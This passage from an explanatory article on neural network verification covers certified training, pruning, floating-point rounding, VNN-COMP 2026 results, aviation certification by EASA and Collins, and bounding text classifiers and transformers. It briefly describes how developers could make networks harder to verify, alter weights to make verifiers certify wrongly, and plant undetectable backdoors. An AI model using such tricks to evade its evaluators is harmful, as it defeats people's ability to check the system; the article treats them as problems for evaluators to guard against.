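| ReLU Stable (penalises unstable neurons) | 99.3% | 96.0% | 4.3% | 1.5% |
| Neuron consistency | 99.0% | 96.0% | 68.7% | 46.3% |

These four networks do about equally well in ordinary tests of accuracy and resistance to attacks, but the share of images with a proof ranges from almost none to nearly half. None of the four methods is certified training with interval bounds, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two approaches is better.

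Adding the consistency term to Madry training raised the proved share for this architecture from 0.2% to 83.4% and lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. In a smaller network, the same combination lowered accuracy by 3.9 points and the proved share by 10 points. The benefit therefore depends on the architecture, even on a dataset as simple as handwritten digits.

Training can also influence the signs of the weights. In the first version of f, the output adds one neuron and subtracts the other, and interval arithmetic overestimates the output's range because both neurons depend on the same x. In the second version, the weights within each layer all have the same sign. Every neuron in a layer then reaches its upper limit at the same input, so the intervals are exact. In *T4V*, Lin, Ivanov and colleagues encourage this by adding a penalty for negative weights to the loss.

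If every layer followed the rule strictly, brightening a pixel could move a given class's score in only one direction, which would be the same for every pixel. That is a severe restriction for image recognition. Lin and colleagues therefore used a mild penalty, and found that it made verification much easier with only a small loss of accuracy and robustness. Beyond a certain penalty strength, the losses outweighed the gains.

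### Removing neurons and weights

Developers can also make a trained network smaller by pruning it. In *Verification of Neural Networks* (2020), Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues compared two pruning methods. Weight pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. Neuron pruning adds a penalty during training that pushes the scaling factors of unimportant neurons towards zero, then removes those neurons. In both cases, the researchers retrained the network to recover some of the lost accuracy.

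They gave three verifiers ten minutes for each problem. For their smaller digit classifier, the number of problems solved was:

| Network | Hidden neurons | Weights | Accuracy | Marabou (of 19) | MIPVerify (of 20) | ERAN (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 112 | 52,896 | 98.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% of weights removed | 112 | 5,290 | 98.2% | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| A quarter of neurons removed | 83 | 40,482 | 98.2% | 6 | 0 | 7 |
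| Three quarters of neurons removed | 27 | 9,624 | 95.1% | 18 | 16 | 20 |

The network with 27 neurons has almost twice as many weights as the one with 5,290 neurons, but it was easier to verify with all three tools. Removing a neuron can save more work than removing a weight because it eliminates a case distinction the tool might have to make, as well as some arithmetic.

The most heavily pruned network was also less robust, with its score under a simple attack falling from 0.322 to 0.170. Pruning also caused numerical trouble. On some networks with many weights close to zero, Marabou immediately reported that no counterexample existed. Guidotti and colleagues suspected rounding problems and counted these cases as timeouts. The experiments used 2020 versions of the tools, so the zeros for the original network don't show what a current verifier could do.

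Unlike Relusplitter, pruning changes the function, so a proof for the pruned network doesn't automatically cover the original.

### What an outside evaluator can do

An evaluator who has the weights can try to verify any network, but the result may be inconclusive. When Liu and colleagues increased the radius to 0.3, α,β-CROWN could not prove any of their four large networks robust on any of the 1,000 images, although attacks failed on more than 91% of the images. For those images, the evaluator would not know whether the network is robust.

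A developer could deliberately make a network harder to verify. Relusplitter does this without training data and leaves the outputs unchanged apart from rounding, so testing the network would not reveal that someone had used it. An evaluator who suspected its use could look for pairs of neurons with opposite weights and merge them again. Undoing an unknown kind of rewriting would be much harder.

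Certified training reduces the risk of an inconclusive result, but only the developer can choose it, before the evaluator receives the network. It also targets a particular specification, usually local robustness at a chosen radius, and an evaluator may want to check a different one. The loss of accuracy can itself be a safety problem, because a classifier that gets 57% of images right is of little use in a robot, even if its answers come with proofs.

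For some tasks, developers don't need to train a network specifically for verification. The ACAS Xu networks predate training with interval bounds, yet the best current tools can prove or disprove all their original properties. For networks with thousands of inputs, verification is more likely to succeed if the developer and evaluator agree on the specification and radius before training starts.

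## Verified networks on real hardware

Most proofs assume that a network calculates with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds most results. The difference matters when a proof succeeds by a narrow margin, or when someone has chosen the weights to exploit the rounding.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Most computers store fractions in floating-point format, as a limited number of significant digits multiplied by a power of two. Double precision keeps 53 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³ (about 9 × 10¹⁵), but just above that only the even ones. The computer therefore rounds 2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³, so

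(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

On paper, both are 1. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits, so the same thing happens at 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

A neuron's weighted sum can have thousands of terms, and a parallel processor divides them among many units that work at the same time. Take the sum 1 + 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, whose exact value is 2:

| How the processor adds | Calculation | Result |
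|---|---|---|
| One term after another | ((1 + 2⁵³) + 1) − 2⁵³ | 0 |
| Two units, each with two neighbouring terms | (1 + 2⁵³) + (1 − 2⁵³) | 1 |
| Two units, each with every second term | (1 + 1) + (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) | 2 |

The order of arithmetic operations depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs the network processes at once. On some systems it also varies from run to run, so the same network can give different outputs for the same input.

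### Theoretical and practical soundness

Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that verifiers prove the wrong statement. They write a classifier so that its outputs are the margins of the correct class over the other classes. In exact arithmetic, robustness around an input x* then means

for every x in D(x*): f(x; θ) ≥ 0,

where D(x*) is the input region and θ stands for the weights. For the deployed network, the statement becomes

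for every x in D_E(x*) and every z in r(x; θ, E): z ≥ 0.

E is the environment, which includes the number format, the hardware, the software and the order of operations. D_E(x*) is the set of inputs in the region that the computer can represent. r(x; θ, E) is the set of outputs that the deployed network can produce for x. A verifier is theoretically sound if the statement about f is true whenever the verifier returns "holds", and practically sound if the statement about r is true whenever it does.

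A property that holds for a network f in exact arithmetic can fail when a computer runs the network, because rounding can make a margin of a billionth negative. The property can also hold for every input the computer can represent but fail for f, because f may have a counterexample that falls between those inputs.

Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because the proof is still about f. Some verifiers use interval arithmetic that rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. These limits always contain the exact value. They also contain the deployed network's value if the verifier adds the terms in the same order as the hardware, but may not otherwise. For the sum in the table, a verifier that pairs every second term needs no rounding and gets 2 for both limits, while hardware that adds one term after another outputs 0.

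A verifier could in theory search for the order of terms that gives the lowest result. Szász and colleagues prove that sorting the terms by size doesn't always find this order, and they suspect that the general problem is NP-hard. Networks designed to mislead verifiers did so with every verifier they tested. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that rounding can lead complete verifiers to certify non-robust inputs as robust.

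For ordinary networks, the effect is much smaller. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examined three image classifiers that run in single precision. A formally verified program certified images as robust in exact arithmetic, but some of them had a neighbour that the running network classified differently. These failures occurred only at distances between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search at the usual perturbation radii for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, found no failures among the certified test images. In half precision, which keeps 11 binary digits, failures appeared at distances between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³.

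Murray then altered the weights deliberately. The altered networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, but the search now refuted between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certificates at the usual radii. An evaluator can probably ignore rounding in a single-precision network of this kind if they trust the developer, but not otherwise.

### Borderline counterexamples

Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. VNN-COMP used to accept a counterexample if it met the conditions within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance changed the problem, because loosening the conditions of a true specification can make it false. One tool could then correctly prove the original specification while another correctly found a counterexample to the looser one.

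In 2026, a counterexample's input had to lie exactly within the input region. The organisers ran the input through the network on a CPU, using fixed software versions. The counterexample counted as correct if the output violated the specification with no tolerance. If the output fell short of violating it by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still received full points, but the organisers did not penalise other tools for returning "holds".

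The network g from the first example shows how this works. Between x = 1.2 and x = 1.25, its output is 1 + 10(x − 1.2), and the specification requires an output of at most 1.25:

| Submitted x | Output | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.23 | 1.3 | 10 points, and a penalty for every tool that returned "holds" |
| 1.224995 | 1.24995 | 10 points, but no penalty for other tools |
| 1.22 | 1.2 | Loss of 150 points |

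The organisers call the rule a compromise. The tolerance can no longer turn a true specification into a false one, and tools don't lose points over tiny numerical differences. But the reference run also uses rounded arithmetic, so a counterexample very close to the limit might pass on one machine and fail on another. Standardising the software makes the competition's decision reproducible, but that decision may still be wrong for some deployments. Two tools can also still earn full points for opposite verdicts on the same instance.

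### Wrong verdicts

Verifiers can also be wrong because of ordinary programming errors. The 2026 report lists these numbers of incorrect results or missing counterexamples:

| Tool | Count | Where most of them occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | Text classifiers (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | Text classifiers (86) |
| nnenum | 58 | Text classifiers (54) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU (14) |
| ACT | 10 | Distorted images of digits (7) |
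| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators (2) |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU (1) |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench (1) |

Agate's developer, David Shriver, found and has since fixed a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples before they are submitted. None of Agate's counterexamples in the regular track counted as correct. On the text classifiers, 662 specifications were false and Agate received 661 penalties, so it had probably found real counterexamples that the bug then corrupted.

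Each penalty cancels the points from fifteen correct answers. NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 text-classifier instances, but its 86 penalties reduced its score on that benchmark to zero.

The table includes only errors that came to light, so a tool with no penalties may still have made mistakes. For example, according to Zhou and colleagues, Marabou returned "holds" for every instance of the vision transformer benchmark in 2023, and no other tool found a counterexample. Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. This is a reason for caution about ACT's perfect score on the same benchmark in 2026.

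### SoundnessBench

Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench in response to this problem. For each network, they included ten instances without a planted counterexample alongside those with one, so that developers could not assume that every specification was false. They kept the networks small because testers learn nothing about a verifier's bugs when it runs out of time.

On one network with average pooling, α,β-CROWN returned "holds" for all nine false specifications when it split on neurons, and for six of the nine when it split the input region. The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly returned "holds" for 29 of 30 false specifications on three networks, one with tanh neurons and two vision transformers. No verifier gave a false proof for the plain fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, which are the types developers have tested most. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no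 false proofs, but neither supported the vision transformers.

The competition uses its own version of the benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues report that every 2025 instance had a counterexample, so any "holds" result pointed to a bug. The 2026 version has 60 instances, and five tools each proved 14 of them. α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed the benchmark, found 45 counterexamples, more than any other tool, but its only penalty of the competition put it in second place. Vibecheck came first with 39 counterexamples and no penalties.

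SoundnessBench tests a verifier the way test inputs test a network. It can expose a bug in the layers it includes, but passing it doesn't prove that the verifier is sound.

### A verifier written by an AI model

Vibecheck also came second overall, with 2,278.6 points to α,β-CROWN's 2,344.0. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They describe it as "vibe-coded", which usually means telling an AI model what a program should do and leaving most of the code to it.

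Vibecheck's results in the regular track consist of 1,161 counterexamples, which are easy to check, and 1,947 proofs, whose correctness depends on Vibecheck's code.

Vibecheck received no penalties, which is encouraging but only limited evidence that its proof code is correct. It found a counterexample itself for most of the specifications known to be false, which left few where it could have wrongly returned "holds". Its agreement with other verifiers is also some evidence, but it uses many of the same published methods and could make the same mistakes.

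All of this applies to human-written code too. The average-pooling bug affected two of the most established verifiers until SoundnessBench exposed it. The best reason to trust a result is a separate check of it, whoever wrote the program.

Murray, for example, used Claude Code and ChatGPT to help develop the mathematical proofs behind the method and write them in Rocq, a language in which a computer checks every step. Murray audited the definitions, assumptions and theorem statements, and Rocq checked the reasoning that connects them. The Python program that issues the certificates was also written with AI, but it has not been proved correct. Murray tested it against a formally verified program on three networks.

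### Proofs for a separate checker

A verifier can make its results checkable by recording a proof for each "holds". For the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), the proof can use the same on/off cases as before. When both neurons are on, with outputs a₁ and a₂, the network's output y satisfies the equations y − a₁ + a₂ = 0, a₁ − x = 0 and a₂ − x + 1 = 0. Multiplying these by 1, 1 and −1 and adding them gives y − 1 = 0, which rules out an output above 1.25. The verifier only has to record the three multipliers, called a proof vector. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

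The complete proof consists of the tree of cases and a vector for each final case. In larger networks, the verifier also tightens limits as it runs, and each tightened limit needs its own vector. The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility, then checks the vectors by multiplication and addition. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) points out that the checker needs no division, which makes it less sensitive to rounding. If rounding has caused the verifier to report wrongly that a property holds, the check fails and the user gets a warning.

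The main cost is the size of the proofs. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, measured it for the proof-producing version of Marabou and then tried to shrink the proofs. Their program drops tightened limits that no contradiction depends on. It also drops limits when a contradiction has enough room to spare without them. With both neurons on in the example, y is 0.25 below the forbidden range, so a slightly looser limit would do. These are averages per query on a single processor:

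| Networks | Version | Proof vectors | Verification | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Original | 302,021 | 266 s | 66 s |
| ACAS Xu | Minimised | 52,890 | 295 s | 8 s |
| CORA (digits) | Original | 49,202 | 1,278 s | 1,633 s |
| CORA (digits) | Minimised | 8,820 | 1,583 s | 266 s |

For the CORA network, checking the original proofs took longer than finding them. The original version solved 123 of 180 ACAS Xu queries and ran out of its 16 gigabytes of memory on the other 57. Removing only the unused limits eliminated the memory failures and raised the number solved to 151, but the other 29 queries reached the five-hour time limit. The best competition tools, with more powerful hardware, solve every ACAS Xu instance in under two minutes. Isac and colleagues included every VNN-COMP benchmark on which proof-producing Marabou runs reasonably well. The largest network in those benchmarks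 has 1,750 hidden neurons.

Better software can shorten many proofs, but perhaps not all. If every true specification had a proof of moderate length, two classes of problems called NP and coNP would be equal, and nobody knows whether they are.

The proof checker also needs to be verified. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) presents a checker written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. The checker computes without rounding, and its developers can prove its code correct, but they had not finished doing so when the paper was published.

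A checker can catch a verifier's mistakes, but even a perfect one confirms only a statement about exact real numbers and does not account for rounding in the deployed network.

### Allowing for rounding

Murray's method adds rounding in the deployed network to the proof itself. It relies on a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the correct class's margin can shrink as the input moves. If the margin at an image is m and the input moves by at most ε, the class cannot change in exact arithmetic as long as m > Lε. Here ε is ordinary straight-line distance, not the largest change to a single pixel. Murray's check subtracts two further amounts:

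m − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

where E₁ limits the rounding error at the image itself and E₂ limits it at every other input within ε. If m is 2, L is 5 and ε is 0.3, for example, 0.5 remains, so the image passes if the two rounding errors together are below 0.5. The limits build on textbook results about sums, which hold for any order of addition.

A stricter check certifies fewer images. The table gives the share of test images that the network classified correctly and the method certified in single precision. For the last column, Murray also ran the network in double precision to obtain tighter error limits:

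| Dataset | Exact arithmetic | With rounding | With extra measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| EMNIST (letters and digits, 62 classes) | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The CIFAR-10 and EMNIST networks have the same architecture apart from their inputs and outputs, so depth and width do not explain the large loss on CIFAR-10. Murray attributes it to the much larger number of input values in colour photographs, which allows larger rounding errors, and to the smaller radius.

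After a one-off calculation of up to a few minutes per network, each check took 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop. Allowing for rounding did not reduce the number of images certified in double precision, but in half precision the method could not certify any. It also correctly certified none on the deliberately altered networks, whose weights magnify rounding errors.

The experiments covered only fully connected networks trained to keep L small. The theory assumes standard rounding rules, and Murray leaves specialised hardware routines for future work. Other tools that allow for rounding are more limited. One of them, ERAN, certified almost nothing in single-precision mode on four of the five image networks in Murray's comparison. Methods that translate the network into C code and use a general program verifier have reached 170,000 parameters, but solve few problems at that scale.

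Developers can also switch to fixed-point arithmetic, in which every number is a whole multiple of the same small step, such as 1/256. Adding such numbers is exact in any order, as long as the total fits in the available digits. Multiplication still requires rounding, but the error has a known limit. Szász and colleagues mention this as a way to achieve practically sound verification. But developers have to convert the network before verifying it, and a coarse step can reduce accuracy.

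## An aircraft maintenance network and its regulator

Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft equipment, supplied VNN-COMP with three networks that estimate a mechanical part's remaining useful life, or how much longer it will last. With a good estimate, an airline can replace a bearing when it is worn instead of on a fixed schedule. Collins also used this task in a joint study with the EU's aviation regulator, which has to decide what evidence a developer must provide before such a network goes into service.

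### Three kinds of specification

Each network reads measurements from several sensors at successive time steps. Twenty sensors and 20 time steps, for example, would give 400 inputs. The three networks have 400 to 800 inputs and 60,000 to 262,000 parameters. They contain only convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLU, and all three learned from the same recordings of parts wearing out in flight. The output is a number, not a class, so each specification has to state which numbers are acceptable. Ladner and colleagues describe three kinds:

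| Kind | What changes in the input | What the estimate must do |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 2 to 16 readings, by 5% to 40% | Stay close to its original value |
| Monotonicity | Readings shift in one direction, by 5% to 20% | Move only in the expected direction |
| If-then | Readings vary within given ranges | Stay within a given range |

A monotonicity specification might require that the estimated life does not rise when the readings indicate more wear. An if-then specification might require a high estimate whenever all readings are typical of a new bearing.

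Current tools can handle specifications of this size. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved or refuted all but three instances in the group of fifteen benchmarks that includes the Collins instances, so it left at most three Collins instances undecided.

### From a requirement to a proof

The engineers started from requirements that should hold everywhere. For robustness, the ideal statement would be

for all x and x′ that differ by at most δ: |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ T,

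where T is the largest acceptable change in the estimate. Both x and x′ can vary over the whole input space, which makes this very hard to prove. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, therefore fixed x at one point of the test data at a time, so that only x′ could vary. They wrote the resulting local properties as linear constraints and gave them to an existing verifier. In *Benchmark* (2024), Kirov and Rollini thank two colleagues for the bearing data and for feedback on the properties.

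Their method uses abstract interpretation, the general approach behind interval bounds and zonotopes, to try to prove a property, and simulation to look for a counterexample. If neither succeeds, it remains unknown whether the property holds.

Proving every local property doesn't prove the global one. Kirov and colleagues left it to future work to gather evidence that the local checks are an adequate substitute and to derive a mathematical limit on the error the substitution introduces.

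A robustness specification that varies 16 of 400 readings fixes the other 384 at exactly their recorded values. On a new flight, practically all 400 would differ at least slightly from any recording, so the new readings would lie outside the region of every such specification, however many test points the engineers had used.

A network that output "500 hours" for every input would satisfy all the robustness specifications, like the classifier that always answers "cat". It would also satisfy the monotonicity specifications if they only forbid movement in the wrong direction. It would violate an if-then specification only if 500 hours were outside the required range.

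### The joint study of 2023

In April 2023, Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the report *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA). Learning assurance is EASA's term for evidence that a developer has properly prepared the data, trained the model and checked the result. The test case was an estimator for bearings, intended for maintenance on the ground.

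According to EASA's summary of the study, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, formal methods can help check stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several certification objectives. The researchers also used statistical methods, including to check data quality. They recommended no particular tool and concluded that formal methods needed further development before they could handle models with many inputs.

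Collins had a commercial interest in the outcome. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a talk by a Collins researcher, lists "positioning Collins as a tech leader in the area" among the project's goals. This interest makes the admission that the tools did not yet scale more credible.

Cofer also explains why aviation can't simply reuse its existing software checks for neural networks. For ordinary aircraft software, engineers trace the code back to requirements and measure how much of it the tests exercise. Both checks help them find code that no requirement calls for. In a neural network, no single weight corresponds to a requirement, and it is easy to reach 100% coverage without detecting unintended behaviour.

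### Which evidence EASA wants

The most detailed public list is in Issue 02 of EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. These are some of its objectives:

| Objective | What the developer should show | Main source of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DM-07 | The data are traceable to their source, and the test data are independent of the training data | Data records |
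| LM-05 | How the error changed during training | Training records |
| LM-07 | Training is reproducible | Training process |
| LM-11 | Changes in the training data or random starting weights do not destabilise learning | Training process |
| LM-09 | How well the trained model performs on the test data | Network and test data |
| LM-10 | The trained model meets its requirements | Network |
| LM-12 | Expected disturbances, such as sensor noise, do not upset the output | Network |
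| LM-13 | The model copes with adverse conditions, rare cases and deliberate attacks | Network |

None of these objectives requires a formal proof. For LM-13, EASA calls formal methods promising but says they "appear to be limited to local evaluations". That description fits the Collins robustness specifications, but it is too pessimistic for networks with very few inputs, because the ACAS Xu proofs cover whole types of aircraft encounter.

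The limitation matters because LM-12 applies to the whole operational design domain (ODD), the full range of conditions the system is meant for. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA wants evidence that this domain has no safety gaps. EASA suggests, among other options, dividing the domain into boxes and checking the data and the model's stability in each. Splitting the range of each of 400 inputs in two gives about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ boxes, so any real data set would leave almost all of them empty. Many of those boxes would contain combinations of readings that never occur, but someone would have to show which ones.

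### Performance on new data

Objective LM-04 concerns the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's average error on its training data and its average error in operation. EASA gives a classical formula for limiting this gap before any testing:

gap < √((d · log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N)

N is the number of training examples, d measures the complexity of the model family, and the limit holds with probability 1 − δ. If d were 60,000, roughly the number of weights in the smallest Collins network, and error were measured from 0 to 1, the developer would need about 44 million examples to bring the limit below 0.1. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for neural networks unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data.

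A separate test set gives an upper limit on a model's true average error that doesn't depend on the model's complexity. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 230 independent test examples are enough to show with 99% confidence that the true average error is less than 0.1 above the measured one. A margin of 0.01 requires about 23,000 examples.

These numbers assume that the developer did not use the test examples to train or select the network, and that the examples are a random sample of the inputs it will receive in service. An evaluator can't confirm either assumption from the weights. Counting the examples is also tricky for bearings, because overlapping stretches of readings from the same bearing are nearly identical. A thousand such stretches from ten bearings provide far less evidence than a thousand independent examples.

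Collins has since worked on replacing the statistical limit with a proven one. Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* presents a method that aims for a mathematical guarantee instead of a confidence level.

### Rules and standards in 2026

Developers still have only guidance and drafts to work from. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on November 10, 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications that respond to the requirements of the EU AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that it was the first of two stages and that the public had three months to comment. The second proposal was expected in 2026, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. EASA (2026) included only the first proposal when it listed its recent work for a conference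 of aviation authorities in September.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a draft of Issue 03 of its guidance. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules or logic. It also covers systems that operate with little or no human intervention. Comments closed on August 12.

The aviation industry is writing its own standard for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The committee writing it has existed since 2019 and opened a draft for comment in August 2025. At that time, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two standards bodies involved, aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a new target of December 31.

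Under the planned process that Cofer outlined in 2023, developers would have to show that their data are complete and representative, then check the trained model for unintended behaviour. They would also have to show that the version on the aircraft's hardware preserves the model's properties.

### What access to training adds

The weights and architecture of a finished network determine all its outputs, so EASA is wrong, read literally, when it writes that for machine learning "the behaviour of the model cannot be separated from the data" and the learning process. As a claim about evidence, the statement is mostly right. Nobody can write down the correct remaining life for every possible pattern of readings, so most of what people want from the estimator is never written into a specification.

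Where there is a specification, a proof that the network meets it can replace trust in the training. Objective LM-11 concerns whether slightly different data might have led to a worse network. If a sound verifier has proved that the actual network's estimate stays within its limits, that property holds even if different data would have produced a worse network. EASA also currently rejects any network that continues to learn in use, so the weights will remain the ones covered by the proof.

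Verification can also uncover faults without any information about training. Cofer describes how researchers used Marabou to analyze a Boeing collision-avoidance network. As they expected, the aircraft always turned away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction. But it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. The researchers could find this fault because they had thought to check that situation.

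A proof can't show that the data were representative. Suppose all the recorded bearings came from short flights in mild climates. The test points would come from the same flights, so the network might do well on them and satisfy every specification around them, but still be badly wrong about a bearing that has spent years in desert heat. An evaluator would have to find out where the data came from, or collect new data from other aircraft. The second option doesn't require access to the training run, but bearings can take a long time to wear out, and the developer may own the only good recordings.

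The amount of this evidence needed depends on what happens when the network is wrong. For functions whose failure would have only minor effects, Cofer proposes testing the network as a black box, though the developer might still have to supply the training data. For the most critical functions, Cofer would allow only networks that are small or have a few well-defined sensor inputs. Their developers would have to manage data rigorously and show that the network has no unintended behaviour, possibly with a formal proof. EASA suggests that a tool may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently checks its outputs. An estimator that lets an airline skip inspections would therefore need much stronger evidence than one whose results a mechanic always checks.

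Records of the data and training can't rule out all hidden behaviour either. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can feasibly detect some kinds of hidden behaviour from the finished network, even with the training data. A sound proof still rules out any hidden behaviour that would violate the specification within its input region. For behaviour the proof doesn't cover, the evaluator has to consider who trained the network and whether an independent party controlled the process.

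## Text filters and small language models

Engineers can define an input region for a bearing's sensor readings by letting the numbers vary by 5%. Sentences aren't numerical, so researchers who verify text-processing software first convert each sentence into a list of numbers and define the region in terms of those numbers.

### A filter for chatbot questions

Almost a third of the regular instances in VNN-COMP use text classifiers from safeNLP, a benchmark that Marco Casadio and colleagues built from two collections of sentences. One, R-U-A-Robot, covers users asking whether they are talking to a machine, because EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when asked. The other covers medical questions, where a chatbot could give harmful advice. A network that recognises such questions can filter messages to a larger chatbot, which could then give a fixed, approved answer.

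The filter first uses Sentence-BERT, a language model, to turn a sentence into 30 numbers, called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings usually get similar embeddings. A network with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons then classifies the embedding as positive or negative. The tools have to verify only this second network, which has 4,226 weights.

To build an input region, Casadio and colleagues took a positive sentence and generated variants of it. They changed characters and words, and they used another language model, Vicuna, to rephrase the whole sentence. The region is the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all the variants. Here is a made-up example with two numbers instead of 30:

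| Variant | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Are yuo a robot? | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Are you a machine? | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Am I talking to a computer? | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Box | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.9 |

The specification requires the network to assign the positive class to every point in the box, which is easy to check for a network this small. Ladner and colleagues allowed 20 seconds per instance, and α,β-CROWN proved 418 of the 1,080 specifications. The other 662 are false, although Casadio and colleagues had trained the networks against attacks inside these boxes.

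A counterexample is a point in the box and may not correspond to any sentence. The box contains infinitely many points, but only finitely many sentences have a given length, so almost none of the points is the embedding of a sentence someone could type. In the example, the corner (0.8, 0.9) is in the box but far from all three variants, and a box in 30 dimensions has about a billion corners. The 662 counterexamples therefore don't show that the filter fails on 662 real questions.

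The box could also wrongly include the embedding of a different question, such as "Do you like robots?", because its construction does not rule this out. The specification would then require the wrong answer to that question, and a proof would guarantee that the network gives it.

The proof doesn't cover Sentence-BERT either, because the specification starts from the 30 numbers. If a user asks "Is there a human behind this?", Sentence-BERT may place the question outside every box, where no proof applies. To cover all variants of a question, including those nobody has generated, a verifier would have to start from the text and bound the language model as well.

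### What makes a transformer hard to bound

Sentence-BERT is a transformer, like nearly all current language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers. Its attention heads then move information between tokens. For each token i, a head computes three lists: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It combines them as follows:

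score: aᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ)/√d

weight: sᵢⱼ = exp(aᵢⱼ) / (the sum of exp(aᵢₘ) over all tokens m)

output: oᵢ = the sum of sᵢⱼvⱼ over all tokens j

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and d is their length. The weights for token i add up to 1. The token with the largest weight is the head's top target for i.

As in the vision transformers, attention multiplies values that both depend on the input. Suppose x and y are two such values, each between −1 and 1. Neither (x + 1)(y + 1) nor (1 − x)(1 − y) can be negative, which gives two planes that lie below the product:

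xy ≥ −x − y − 1 and xy ≥ x + y − 1

A verifier can use either plane, or any blend of the two. Say it needs a lower bound on xy + ½(x + y), whose true minimum is −1:

| Share of the second plane in the blend | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | −2 |
| ¼ | −1 |
| ½ | −2 |
| 1 | −4 |

The 2020 method of Zhouxing Shi and colleagues always uses the first plane. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, point out that all these blends have the same average distance from the product, so the average gives no reason to prefer one. The distance matters at the input where the specification comes closest to failing, so they adjust each blend by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does with its slopes.

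*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) derives the same family of bounds in a different way. The larger of two planes p and q equals p + ReLU(q − p). Replacing the ReLU with a line of slope α gives p + α(q − p), which is a blend of the two planes. Existing methods for choosing the slope of a ReLU neuron can therefore choose the blend.

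Even a good blend leaves a gap, whose average size is the half-widths of the two factors' ranges multiplied together. Doubling both ranges therefore makes the gap four times as large. A single attention score in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, adds up 64 products of two factors.

Softmax, the formula for the weights, makes the bounds less precise for a different reason: a verifier that bounds each weight separately ignores that they add up to 1. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three weights, which lie between 0.5 and 0.7, between 0.3 and 0.5, and between 0.2 and 0.4. Taken separately, the first two could both be 0.5, so the verifier can't prove that the first is larger. But the three lower limits add up to 1, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

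Transformers also use layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales each token's list of numbers so that its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. This involves dividing by the original standard deviation, so the limits on the result become enormous if the verifier can't rule out a standard deviation close to zero. With plain intervals, Zhang and colleagues got ranges about 10¹⁵ wide in BERT-tiny, a model with 4.4 million parameters. They avoid this by using the fact that if n numbers add up to 0 and their squares add up to at most n, none of them can exceed √(n − 1). For GPT-2, which uses lists of 768 numbers, this limit is about 27.7 for any input, before the model applies its learned scaling.

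### Small transformers in 2026

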